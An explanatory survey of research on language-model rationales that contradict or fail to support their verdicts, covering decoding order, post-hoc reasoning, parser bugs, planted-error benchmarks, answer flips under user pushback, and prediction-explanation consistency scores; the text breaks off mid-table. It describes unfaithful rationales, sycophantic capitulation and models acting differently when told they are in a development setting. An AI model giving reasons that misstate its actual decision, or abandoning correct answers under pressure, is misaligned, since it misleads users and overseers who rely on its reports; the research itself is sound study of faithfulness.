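# Language-model rationales that contradict the verdict they accompany

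## What it means for a rationale to contradict a verdict

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now make decisions, such as whether a comment breaks a website's rules or what mark an essay deserves. The output tends to have two parts, a verdict and a rationale. The verdict is the decision, which may be a label, a letter, a score, or an accept or reject. The rationale is the text the model gives as the reason for its verdict, and it can come before or after the verdict. Usually the two agree, but sometimes the rationale supports a different decision from the one in the verdict.

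Take an invented loan application. The applicant wants $18,000 for a delivery van. Take-home pay is $4,000 a month, of which $1,800 (45%) already goes on other debts, and the applicant missed two payments last year. On the other hand, the applicant has worked for one employer for nine years and has $7,000 in savings. The lender asks a model to answer "approve", "decline for now" (the applicant may try again in six months) or "decline", and to give a reason. Here are four outputs it might return:

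| | Verdict | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting rationale | Decline | Existing debts take 45% of take-home pay, and the applicant missed two payments last year. Another loan would be too hard to repay. |
| Contradiction | Decline | Nine years with one employer and $7,000 in savings outweigh two missed payments. The applicant can afford this loan and should get it. |
| One-sided rationale | Decline | The applicant has worked for the same employer for nine years and has $7,000 in savings. |
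| Difference of degree | Decline for now | Existing debts take 45% of take-home pay, and the applicant missed two payments last year. The burden is severe and will last for years. |

A rationale contradicts its verdict when, read alone, it supports a different one. A reader who saw the rationale in that row without the verdict "decline" would guess "approve".

A one-sided rationale states only facts that count against its verdict but doesn't draw the opposite conclusion, so it is less clear whether the two contradict each other. For example, a rationale for declining a loan might say only that the applicant has a job and savings. A banker could accept both facts and still decline because of debts the rationale leaves out. An auditor (a person or second model that checks whether a rationale supports its verdict) has to infer the opposite conclusion before calling the output contradictory,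 and two careful auditors might disagree.

A rationale and a verdict differ in degree when they point the same way but the verdict is milder or harsher than the rationale warrants. For example, a rationale may cite debts that will last for years while the verdict invites the applicant to reapply in six months. Some systems produce almost only this kind of mismatch. *A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales* (2026) describes a model that grades the speech of second-language learners. Most of the model's mismatches were one step wide, such as a neutral comment beside a negative label, and almost none were reversals.

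Consistency between a rationale and its verdict does not determine whether the verdict is right. If the applicant deserves the loan, the first output is consistent but wrong. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) distinguishes consistency from factuality. An explanation is consistent if it entails the model's answer, and factual if the input supports it. The paper gives examples of each failing in InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time. Asked who was older, George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson, the model correctly copied their birth dates from the passage (1835 and 1808) but answered Atzerodt, which contradicts those dates. Asked about the length of a manga series, it took the number 64 from a decoy sentence about another series and answered 64, so its rationale was false but consistent with its verdict.

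### How a model writes the two parts

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far: the instructions, the application, and whatever it has already written. It picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats. It produces the verdict by this same process. *FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) likewise defines self-explaining models as those that output the label and rationale as one sequence.

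Call the application $x$, the verdict $y$, and the tokens of the rationale $r_1, \dots, r_n$. If the rationale comes first, the probability of the whole output is

$$P(r, y \mid x) = \left[\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})\right] P(y \mid x, r).$$

The last factor depends on the rationale, so a favorable rationale will normally make "approve" more likely. But it also depends on $x$, which still includes the missed payments, and no rule sets the probability of "decline" to zero after a favorable rationale. If that probability is 4%, a system that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities will print a contradiction after about one in 25 such rationales. A system that always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) will print one only when "decline" is still the most likely token after the favorable rationale.

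If the verdict comes first, the order of the factors changes:

$$P(y, r \mid x) = P(y \mid x) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(r_t \mid x, y, r_{<t}).$$

Now the rationale does not appear in the verdict's factor at all. Ye and Durrett call the two arrangements explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain, and they point out that in the latter, under greedy decoding, the explanation cannot influence the label. The model has already written it. The influence can still run the other way, and generally does, because the model writes each word of the rationale with "decline" in front of it. But that too is a tendency and not a constraint, and Ye and Durrett saw inconsistent explanations in both orders. (Many recent models also write a long stretch of working before either part. This gives both parts more to draw on, but it does not force them to draw on the same bits of it.)

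Coupling is the degree to which the content of the rationale and the verdict constrain each other, and researchers can measure it. *READER* (2026), which presents a detector of AI-written text, uses two checks. The first is whether the rationale contains a statement naming the same label as the verdict. The second is whether a separate classifier can recover the verdict from the rationale alone, with the label words removed.

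### Where a mismatch can come from

Suppose the lender finds the second output, the flat contradiction, in its files. The contradiction could have at least four causes, and they require different fixes.

The model may have settled on "decline" before it wrote any reasoning, or independently of it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that a simple linear classifier could often predict a model's final answer from its internal activations (the numbers it computes as it reads and writes) at the last token before the reasoning began. They then added a vector to the activations during the reasoning to push the model toward the wrong answer. When the answer flipped, they often saw one of two patterns. In non-entailment, the model stated true premises and gave a conclusion that did not follow from them. In confabulation, it made up a false premise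 that supported the answer. So the same cause can produce either a visible contradiction or a rationale that matches its verdict. Because the push was artificial, the experiment shows that contradictions can arise this way but not how often they ordinarily do.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) gives an example that was not artificially induced. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive, but the open model Qwen3-8B mostly recommended walking. In one output that Jo analyzes, the reasoning compared walking speed, weather and effort, and mentioned the car's location once without pursuing it. The model answered "walk", though nothing in its reasoning established that. The study is small, with one model and one question, and the example is closer to a rationale that fails to support its verdict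 than to one that flatly contradicts it.

The model may instead have reached the right conclusion and attached the wrong label to it. Suppose the lender's form asks "Should we refuse this application?" A model whose processing favors the applicant has to write "no" to express that, but it may write "yes". Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, studied this by separating a model's internal judgment from the verdict it prints. They compared the model's internal state on the same input under different instructions and found that the differences lay mostly along a few directions. Removing those directions from a linear predictor left a reading of the judgment that depended much less on how the model had to express it. When the question was "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the models' own verdicts separated right answers from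 wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.665, compared with 0.802 for the isolated judgment (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This shows that a model can give a bad verdict even when its internal judgment is good, but the models wrote no rationales in this experiment, so it cannot show that a rationale would have followed the judgment.

*Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (Ekekezie, 2026) reports two outputs in which the rationale contradicts the verdict. GPT-5-mini read a draft and a grader's criticism of it, then had to rule the grader's assessment "correct" or "incorrect". In its rationale on a draft about a thermostat, it rightly concluded that the grader was mistaken, but its verdict was "correct". In its rationale on a draft about a subscription plan, it wrongly rejected the grader's criticism, and its verdict was again "correct". The model may have applied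 the label to the draft instead of to the grader's assessment. That would explain both outputs, since the model rejected the criticism of the draft both times, but Ekekezie does not test this explanation.

Sometimes the facts in the rationale are right, but the auditor and the model disagree about when a label applies. An auditor reads "severe" and expects "decline", while the model may reserve "decline" for applicants in worse trouble. Clearer label definitions would help in such cases, but would do little if the model had settled on its answer in advance. Ekekezie describes a case that only appears to be a contradiction. A draft proposed raising a patient's dose from 20 mg and named 15 mg as the dose to return to if the change went badly. The grader marked this as an error. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed that the draft should have named 20 mg. It still ruled the grader's assessment "incorrect"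 because it applied a stricter standard than the experiment did and judged that the grader had reached the right conclusion by partly faulty reasoning.

Finally, the contradiction may come from a software bug rather than from the model. Most studies and products use a short program called a parser to find the verdict in the model's raw text and store it, and a bug in the parser can make it store the wrong verdict.

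*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) describes a parsing error that changed a judge's verdicts. The study measured how often small models abandon correct answers when a user objects. An LLM judge, meaning a language model that scores or compares other outputs, labeled each answer CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. The first run on a pilot sample returned 190 correct, 0 incorrect, 10 retracted and 0 unclear, and it gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model perfect initial accuracy on trivia questions. The researchers knew this was wrong because they had read transcripts in which the model committed to a wrong answer. The parser first checked whether the judge's text contained "CORRECT", which is also part of "INCORRECT", so it recorded every INCORRECT as CORRECT. The researchers fixed this by matching whole words and testing for INCORRECT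 first. Because they had saved the transcripts, they only had to repeat the grading.

If that judge had also written rationales, the records would have paired every explanation of why an answer was wrong with the verdict CORRECT, and an analyst working from the records would have found many apparent contradictions. A similar error occurred in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026), which asked models to choose among several options and found that the parser sometimes stored an option the model had just rejected. One response chose option E and then explained what was wrong with A, and the parser stored A. With the bug in place, six of the study's effects would have passed its significance test instead of four. Anyone who finds a contradiction should therefore check the raw output before attributing it to the model.

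### Conflicts across inputs, and faithfulness

Earlier work studied explanations that contradict each other, rather than the verdicts they accompany. *Make Up Your Mind!* (Camburu, Shillingford et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical model that answers two questions about the same image. Asked whether there is an animal in the image, it answers yes, "because there is a dog in the image". Asked whether it can see a Husky, it answers no, "because there is no dog in the image". Each rationale supports its own verdict, so a reader can find the conflict only by comparing the two outputs.

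A model for natural language inference (NLI), the task of classifying whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral to another, gave conflicting explanations for nearly identical inputs. Given a premise about a man snowboarding, it labeled one hypothesis as entailed because snowboarding happens outside, and a nearly identical one as contradicted because snowboarding does not happen outside. The explanations conflicted across inputs even though each label was tied to its explanation about as closely as a design allows, with a separate network choosing the label from the explanation alone.

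According to Camburu and colleagues, such a pair means that at least one explanation misdescribes how the model decided, or that the model decided badly on at least one input. The pair does not show which. The model may have detected the dog when processing one question and missed it when processing the other, in which case both explanations accurately describe a faulty process.

A rationale is faithful if it reports what actually produced the verdict, and it can agree with the verdict without doing so. The first loan output cites the applicant's debts, but it would read the same if the applicant's postcode had tipped the model toward "decline". In a real example from Cox and colleagues, pushing the model toward "yes" on a sports question led it to write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer. Their push had changed the answer, but the rationale gave a different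 reason.

Chan and colleagues make the same point from the side of measurement. A common score for consistency asks how much the rationale helps an observer guess the verdict:

$$\Phi = \text{accuracy}(y \mid x, r) - \text{accuracy}(y \mid x).$$

If a rationale is judged only by its consistency with the verdict, the ideal rationale is the verdict itself. An observer who reads "Decline, because the answer is decline" learns the label but almost nothing about how the model arrived at it, so consistency alone cannot capture faithfulness.

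A contradiction is no better as evidence of what happened inside the model. The second loan output could mean that the model reached the conclusion in the rationale and slipped when giving the verdict, or that the verdict was its real decision and the rationale played no part in it. Scoring Ekekezie's two GPT-5-mini outputs by verdict makes the thermostat output an error and the subscription output a success, and scoring them by rationale reverses both results. Ekekezie holds that the stated rationale is not enough to determine which computation produced the verdict.

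More direct tests change what a rationale names and query the model again. When a model in Rastogi's study rejected an option because its profile lacked, for example, a date of death, Rastogi added a sentence that supplied one. In one of three experimental designs, this moved the choice toward the rejected option clearly more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. But the strongest effect in the study came from where a sentence was added, regardless of its content. The same irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when added to the option the model had rejected by name than to one it had never mentioned. Even after such an intervention, Rastogi considers it unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

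## Reasoning questions where the answer departs from the reasoning

Questions with a known right answer are convenient for finding contradictions because researchers can mark the reasoning and the answer separately. Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, marked both by hand for GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus, all now several generations old. In each question, the model had to work out what an ambiguous word, usually a pronoun, referred to. The questions came from three public sets: WinoBias and WinoGender, which test whether a model relies on gender stereotypes about occupations, and WinoGrande, which tests how well it uses context. People find the questions very easy.

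In one WinoBias question, a guard is a big fan of a writer "because he was the best at writing romantic novels", and the model has to say who "he" is. The model reasoned that a fan is someone who enjoys another person's work and that the guard enjoyed the writer's romantic novels, but then answered that "he" was the guard.

Liu and colleagues call this output self-contradictory, but they use the term for other things as well. They split the reasoning into steps and set $r_i = 1$ if step $i$ is correct and $0$ if it is wrong. They set $a = 1$ if the answer is right and $0$ if it is wrong. An output is self-contradictory if it meets any of these conditions:

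| Type | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1: correct reasoning, wrong answer | $r_i = 1$ for every $i$, and $a = 0$ | The guard and the writer, above. |
| Type 2: wrong reasoning, right answer | $r_i = 0$ for some $i$, and $a = 1$ | An analyst ran into an attendant "who kept raising his voice". The model reasoned that "his" indicates a male person and therefore means the attendant. |
| Type 3: reasoning at odds with itself | $r_i$ contradicts $r_j$ for some $i \neq j$ | A cleaner got mad at a farmer "because she brought lots of dirt". The reasoning had the farmer bringing the dirt, then inferred that "she" was the cleaner. |

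They took 50 questions from each set and ran every model four ways: with or without six worked examples in the prompt (few-shot or zero-shot), and with the answer or the reasoning first. Here are the percentages of self-contradictory outputs, with the answer-first rate before the slash and the reasoning-first rate after it:

| Model and prompt | WinoBias | WinoGender | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
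| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 28 / 34 | 60 / 40 | 30 / 16 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 32 / 38 | 26 / 22 | 18 / 20 |
| Mistral 7B, zero-shot | 48 / 46 | 42 / 26 | 24 / 30 |
| Mistral 7B, few-shot | 50 / 44 | 26 / 32 | 26 / 30 |
| Claude 3 Opus, zero-shot | 10 / 64 | 12 / 20 | 6 / 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus, few-shot | 10 / 8 | 2 / 6 | 4 / 4 |

### How many of these are contradictions

These rates are high, but most of the outputs they count do not have a rationale that contradicts the verdict. In the Type 2 example, the reasoning supports the answer "the attendant", but does so badly. The 64% for Claude 3 Opus shows how much such cases can inflate the total. The model answered 90% of those questions correctly, and Type 1 requires a wrong answer, so at most 10% of the outputs can have been Type 1.

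Two of the researchers annotated a larger sample of 2,126 outputs from GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B on WinoBias and WinoGrande, all few-shot and answer-first, and marked 808 (38%) as self-contradictory. Their breakdown by type implies that about 182 outputs, or 9% of the sample, were Type 1. About 500 of the 808 belonged to a subcategory of Type 2 called begging the question, in which the reasoning assumes its conclusion. In one example, an analyst walked to a cashier to make a deposit, and the model reasoned that "she" was the analyst because the analyst was the one who needed to make a deposit. This reasoning is circular, but a reader would still expect the answer to be "the analyst".

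(The breakdown has two oddities. The WinoGrande figures are identical for both models, which may be a copying error. And the text puts Type 1 at two-thirds of Mistral's self-contradictory outputs on the anti-stereotype WinoBias questions, where the table has 48%. Neither changes much: dropping WinoGrande leaves the estimate at 9%, and using two-thirds raises it to 10%.)

Even 9% is probably too high. Liu and colleagues divide Type 1 into incomplete reasoning (about 167 of the 182), where the model uses all the evidence but never links it to the answer, and missing evidence (about 15), where it uses only part of the sentence. They illustrate both with a carpenter who had to hire an assistant "because he was a friend of a friend". In the missing-evidence example, the rationale was that "he" was the carpenter because the carpenter did the hiring, which, read alone, supports the model's answer,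 "the carpenter". In the incomplete-reasoning example, the rationale was that the carpenter hired the assistant because of their mutual connection, which doesn't clearly favor either person. The guard output is a much clearer case of an answer departing from its reasoning than either example. Some of the 50 or so Type 3 outputs may belong with it, since part of their reasoning favors the other answer.

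*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored 10,734 reasoning traces from small models and found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of correct answers, depending on the model. This is a good reason to distrust the reasoning, but flawed reasoning behind a correct answer is a different problem from a rationale that contradicts its verdict.

The detection results also suggest that the category includes different kinds of cases. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to find the self-contradictory outputs. Its best method was to check for each kind of flaw separately, then combine the results with the answer key. On GPT-3.5's answers to the anti-stereotype WinoBias questions, this reached an F1 of 52.2% (F1 falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms). Four computer science students given the same definitions and examples reached 66.7%. GPT-4 was poor at the task, but the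 students also disagreed with the researchers' labels fairly often.

A cruder method is more informative about contradictions. Liu and colleagues removed the conclusion from the reasoning, put the rest in the prompt, asked the question again and flagged the output if the answer changed. This scored only 20.8% on GPT-3.5's outputs but 58.4% on Mistral's, where Type 1 was much more common. Circular reasoning leads to the same answer again, so this method mainly catches reasoning that supports a different answer.

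### When the answer settles

According to Liu and colleagues, the models in Type 1 cases usually reached an answer before finishing their reasoning. A model would reason about the first person in the sentence, name that person, and never consider the second. This is plausible, but the 2,126 outputs can't establish it, because the prompts told the models to answer first.

In a smaller comparison on 200 anti-stereotype WinoBias questions, GPT-3.5 with worked examples produced 24 Type 1 outputs when it answered first and 44 when it reasoned first. Without worked examples, the counts were 7 and 20. So reasoning first did not make this model's answers follow correct reasoning more closely. One possible explanation is that a model that answers first can then fit its reasoning to that answer.

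*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) directly measured when Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, settled on its answers. The researchers scored each answer option before the reasoning, at each quarter of the way through, and at the end. In 33.8% of the model's errors, the wrong option it finally chose had taken a permanent lead by the midpoint, and in the rest this happened later.

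However, early settling does not usually produce an open contradiction. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examines 168,302 reasoning steps where the text and a running estimate of the model's answer were out of sync. In the most common pattern, which accounted for 37.4% to 75.4% of these steps depending on the model, the estimate had already stabilized and the model kept writing steps that hardly changed it. These steps are superfluous, but they can still agree with the answer.

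### Reasoning models in ordinary use

Reasoning models, which write at length before they reply, often put both an explanation and a final answer in the reply, so there are three texts to compare. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, compare them by stance, meaning the answer that a text supports. They had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning $r$, the explanation $e$ and the final answer $a$ and record the stance of each. An output $o$ is stance-consistent if

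$$\chi(o) = \iota(r, e)\,\iota(e, a) = 1.$$

Here $\iota(u, v)$ is 1 if $u$ and $v$ take the same stance, or if $v$ identifies a specific flaw in $u$ that justifies the change in stance. Otherwise it is 0. If there is no explanation, the test compares the reasoning with the answer directly. If the reasoning on a legal question favors B but the answer is C, the output fails unless the explanation identifies where the reasoning misread the law. On stance labels, o3 agreed well with human annotators (F1 of 0.952).

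RFEval has 7,186 questions in seven tasks, and Han and colleagues put them to twelve open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered every question twice, once normally and once with a flawed argument planted at the start of its reasoning. The table shows results for two of them, Qwen3-32B and R1-Llama-70B (a version of Meta's Llama trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1). The "ordinary" columns give the percentage of outputs that were stance-consistent when no argument was planted. The "planted" columns give the percentage of questions on which the model passed a stricter test, described below, that uses both outputs.

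| Task | Qwen3-32B, ordinary | Qwen3-32B, planted | R1-Llama-70B, ordinary | R1-Llama-70B, planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 95.6 | 24.7 | 87.2 | 27.9 |
| Mathematics | 99.9 | 47.9 | 87.9 | 31.3 |
| Formal logic | 99.7 | 88.6 | 98.1 | 74.0 |
| Claims about scientific tables | 100 | 89.8 | 98.0 | 73.8 |
| Questions on medical abstracts | 100 | 77.7 | 99.4 | 51.4 |
| Legal questions | 99.1 | 89.9 | 98.1 | 80.5 |
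| Accepting or rejecting papers | 96.7 | 91.5 | 66.0 | 51.8 |
| All tasks | 99.1 | 73.3 | 92.6 | 56.5 |

In ordinary use, the stance changed without explanation in about 1% of Qwen3-32B's outputs and 7% of R1-Llama-70B's. Two proprietary models from late 2025, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were 98.5% and 99.8% consistent, though they were tested only on mathematics. Qwen3-8B did worse. It often answered with little or no reasoning, and the paper's breakdown of its failures implies that at least a quarter of its ordinary outputs were inconsistent.

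Some of these breaks are not contradictions. "I don't know" counts as a stance, so an output fails if its reasoning reaches no conclusion but its answer is firm. In the coding task, the answer's stance depends on whether the program passes its tests, so a sound plan followed by a program with one bug can also fail. Some contradictions are missed on mathematics questions where the only stances are "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know". If the reasoning arrives at 40 and the answer is 44, and both are wrong, the output passes because both count as "incorrect".

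Where the break falls also affects whether a user can notice it. In R1-Llama-70B, 84% of the breaks in ordinary outputs came between the reasoning and the explanation. The explanation and the answer then agreed, so a user who read only those would have seen nothing wrong. In Magistral-Small, a model from the French company Mistral, 82% came between the explanation and the answer, where any reader could notice them.

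Rates of mismatch between reasoning and answer look higher if a study examines only wrong answers. *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test on proverbs in which the completions in options A to D are all wrong, so the correct choice is E. In 14 of Qwen 3's 113 wrong responses (12%), the reasoning ended with a sentence like "The answer is X", but the model then gave a different answer. The reasoning had the right answer all 14 times. In most of the wrong responses, however, the answer matched the reasoning's conclusion.

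Training can loosen the coupling. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, took four Qwen models that read images and trained them by reinforcement learning, with rewards for a correct final answer and the right format but none for the content of the reasoning. They then had GPT-5 compare the conclusion of the reasoning with the final answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was inconsistent on between 8% and 16% of questions, depending on the benchmark. The smallest model, Qwen2-VL-2B, was inconsistent on every question in a set of visual puzzles. This can't be read as a 100% contradiction rate, because the count includes outputs whose reasoning reached no answer at all, and small models often write reasoning with little in it. (*Beg to Differ* (2025), which compares reasoning with answers in six languages, has an "Unknown" category for reasoning that doesn't clearly favor an option.)

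When the reasoning and the answer disagreed in these image models, the answer was right more often than the reasoning. In the proverb study, the reasoning was always right, but that study looked for disagreements only among wrong answers, so the answer could not have been right. Cao and colleagues found that inconsistency often increased during training, possibly because the models were learning to reach the right answer without relying on the written reasoning. When they added a reward for consistency, scored by a small natural language inference model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's inconsistency rate on one puzzle benchmark fell from 12.5% to 2.5%.

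Reasoning that fails to support an answer is more common than reasoning that contradicts it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reviews 697 wrong outputs from a test that required counting. In 434 (62%), a reader could not derive the model's number from the visible reasoning. Some of these traces contradicted the number, but others described counting without doing any, stopped early, or accepted a number stated before the counting began.

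### Planted errors and pushback

The "planted" columns in the table come from an intervention. For each question, Han and colleagues had o3 write a plausible argument with a subtle flaw that led to a wrong answer. GPT-5 screened the arguments and rejected 1,313 of 8,499. The researchers then placed each argument at the start of a model's reasoning, as though the model had written it, and let the model continue. They kept only the questions on which the planted argument opposed the stance of the model's own ordinary reasoning. (The ordinary-use rates cover the same questions.)

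A case passed only if the model's output was consistent both with and without a planted argument. The model's continuation also had to follow consistently from the planted argument, and the planting had to change the stance of the reasoning or the answer. Across the twelve models, 49.7% of cases failed.

That figure is much larger than any plausible rate at which a model's own rationale contradicts its verdict. A model fails the test if it ignores the planted argument, reasons correctly and gives the right answer, because it did not point out the flaw. By the test's definition, it also fails if it points out the flaw and keeps its original stance throughout, because the planted argument changed nothing. In OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, 86% to 88% of the breaks after planting came at the join between the planted argument and the model's continuation, so they are disagreements between the model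 and the researchers' text.

The breaks in other models are more relevant. In R1-Qwen-32B, 63% of them came between the model's new reasoning and its explanation, and across all models the share in mathematics was 62%. In these cases, the model accepted the planted error in its reasoning, then took another position in its explanation without saying why. Han and colleagues call such repairs silent corrections. These corrections are much closer to a rationale that contradicts its verdict, even though the researchers supplied the original error.

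The result depends heavily on how a model treats the planted text, as tests of the two proprietary models show. The researchers could not insert words into these models' reasoning through their interfaces, so they put the flawed argument in an earlier turn of the conversation and asked the model to continue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's consistency fell from 99.8% to 87.4%, and GPT-5.1's from 98.5% to 10.1%. GPT-5.1 often treated the argument as somebody else's and sensibly criticized it.

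Reinforcement learning again appears to have an effect. In two families of 7-billion-parameter models, MiMo and Olmo 3, the versions trained only on worked examples passed the planted test on 60% and 61% of questions. The versions that also had reinforcement learning passed on 46% and 51%. This fits the results of Cao and colleagues, though only one of the two experiments measured ordinary use.

A planted answer can influence a model more than planted reasoning does. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports an experiment in which models received a chain of reasoning and a final line stating the answer, either of which could be wrong. When the reasoning was correct but the answer line was wrong, an 8-billion-parameter model gave the right answer 35% of the time and copied the wrong one 65% of the time. When the reasoning was wrong but the answer line was correct, it gave the right answer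 99% of the time.

A user's objection can also cause a model's answer to depart from its reasoning. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models a question and then challenged the answer in eight further rounds without giving new evidence. One question was about where tonsil tissue is found, and the correct option was C. After the user asked "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B worked through the question again and ended its reasoning with "The answer is C", but its reply to the user was D.

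The researchers looked at the first round in which each initially correct answer turned wrong. In about 50% of these flips, Qwen3-32B's reasoning still reached the right answer. With its thinking mode off, the figure was 13% on general-knowledge questions and 15% on harder academic ones. A second judge, GPT-4o, read the same letter from the reasoning in 86 of 100 such cases and disagreed in only one. (In the other 13, it found no clear conclusion.)

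Li and colleagues take this to mean that a separate reasoning stage creates the gap. However, the difference is much smaller as a share of questions than as a share of flips. On the general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B flipped 12% of its initially correct answers with thinking on and 30% with thinking off. So with thinking on, the first flip contradicted correct reasoning on about 6% of the questions the model had initially answered correctly, compared with 4% with thinking off. The share of flips that contradicted correct reasoning rose from 13% to 50% mostly because thinking prevented many of the flips in which the reasoning would have gone wrong too.

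Li and colleagues also looked at the model's probabilities just before it wrote the answer letter. In 84% of the contradictory cases, the correct letter was the most likely one, with an average probability of 0.82. They conclude that something overrides the reasoning's answer as the model writes its reply, especially when the user has suggested a specific wrong letter. Chance may explain part of this. At that probability, sampling would still produce a different letter about 18% of the time, and the analysis covers only cases where it did.

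To fix the mismatch, Li and colleagues tried rewriting the answer to match the reasoning. On the general-knowledge questions, this made 56% of the cases it touched worse and 13% better. After several rounds of objections, the reasoning mentioned both the user's preferred option and the right one, and the rewritten answer was often the wrong one.

Models sometimes give opposite answers after almost the same reasoning. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) tests models on questions where the information in the prompt conflicts with what they learned in training. In 71 pairs of outputs, a model gave opposite answers to the same question. The reasoning in these pairs scored 96% as high on textual similarity as the reasoning in pairs with matching answers. GPT-4o was an exception, and its reasoning changed along with its answer. Textual similarity is a rough measure, since one added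 "not" can reverse an argument, but the result suggests that much of the reasoning did little to constrain the verdict.

### Shorter reasoning

Long reasoning takes a lot of compute, so developers look for ways to shorten it. In *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether shortening it makes models less consistent. They used a benchmark called ICBench and eight small open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

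In ICBench, researchers first try to make a model change its answer, for example by telling it that it is in a development environment rather than a public one, or by adding a hint that a top student confidently chose A. Among the cases where the answer changed, they then check for self-disagreement, where the reasoning reaches one answer and the model gives another. In one example, the reasoning arrived at 70 but the final answer was 777. The two smallest models, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, disagreed with themselves in more than 30% of these cases. Because this rate covers only answers that changed under an intervention, it is weak evidence of how often the models disagree with themselves in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues list self-disagreement under "scheming", but an error in copying the answer from the reasoning to the final output would look the same.

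They shortened the reasoning in two ways. For NoThinking, they filled the reasoning section with a statement that thinking was finished, so the model went straight to its reply. For the token budget, they told the model to stay under a length limit. Both methods made answers change more often when the prompt changed. With hints in the prompt, NoThinking nearly doubled the inconsistency. Under the token budget, the reasoning section of Qwen3-8B shrank from 78% of the output to 33%, and the model became less likely to mention the hint or setting that had changed its answer.

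These results show that short reasoning makes answers less stable and leaves out more of what influenced them, but not that it contradicts its answer more often. NoThinking leaves no real reasoning for the answer to contradict, and for the token budget, the paper reports omitted influences rather than contradictions.

Yang and colleagues also cut off responses at the token budget, which they set at the model's average output length on each task, so any response that ran over lost its ending. In one of their examples, the response without a hint stopped partway through a calculation and never gave an answer, while the response with a hint opened with "The correct answer is B." The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, marked the pair inconsistent because only one had an answer.

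## Text classifiers and the evidence their explanations cite

A model that sorts text into categories can explain a label by citing features of the text, without giving a chain of steps. Asked why it labeled a hotel review as fake, it might cite vague praise or a lack of detail. Few such features are conclusive, because honest guests write vague praise too. Researchers who study these explanations therefore measure how strongly the cited evidence favors the label over the alternatives.

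### Explanations that fit both labels

In an example from Zhao and Daumé's *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (2025), GPT-4 explains why a hotel review is truthful and also why it is deceptive. Both explanations cite the large amount of positive language in the review as evidence.

Neither explanation contradicts its label. A delighted guest and a paid promoter would both write positively, so someone who read only that sentence couldn't guess the label with any confidence. What the example shows is weak coupling: the label could have been the opposite, and the explanation would hardly have had to change. (*Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* reports a related weakness in toxicity classification, where models gave plausible reasons but became inconsistent when asked how those reasons related to their stance.)

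Zhao and Daumé measure coupling with a score they call PEX, for "Prediction-EXplanation consistency". In its original form, it compares how likely the model is to write the explanation $e$ for the label it predicted, $a$, with how likely it is to write the same explanation for the opposite label, $\lnot a$:

$$C(e) = \log\frac{M(e \mid q, a)}{M(e \mid q, \lnot a)}.$$

Here $M$ is the probability the model assigns, and $q$ is the question, including the text of the review. If the model is equally likely to write "uses a lot of positive language" for either label, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0.

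The probability of a long text is hard to estimate and depends on the text's length, so the experiments use a version that follows from Bayes' rule:

$$C'(e) = \log\frac{M(a \mid q, e)}{M(\lnot a \mid q, e)} - \log\frac{M(a \mid q)}{M(\lnot a \mid q)}.$$

The score measures how much the explanation changes the log-odds of the predicted label. It is the log-odds when the model has both the review and the explanation, minus the log-odds when it has only the review.

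Suppose that a model with only the review gives "truthful" a probability of 90%. The odds are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20. Four different explanations might then score as follows:

| Probability of "truthful" with the explanation | Log-odds with the explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.40 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | −1.79 |
| 20% | −1.39 | −3.58 |

Zhao and Daumé count an explanation as consistent if it scores above 2 and as inconsistent if it scores below 0.

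They tested three small open-weight models on 1,600 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and 2,000 product reviews from Amazon, half of them genuine and half fake. At first, the models did little better than guessing. The researchers trained them on part of the data until they reached an F1 of 93% to 94%, then gave each model its own prediction and asked for the main reasons behind it. The table shows the share of explanations that scored below 0, and the average scores before and after a second round of training that rewarded high scores:

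| Model | Below 0 | Hotel reviews, before / after | Product reviews, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | −5.6 / −0.5 | −6.5 / −3.7 |
| Llama-2 13B | 75.4% | −3.9 / 2.7 | −4.4 / −1.8 |
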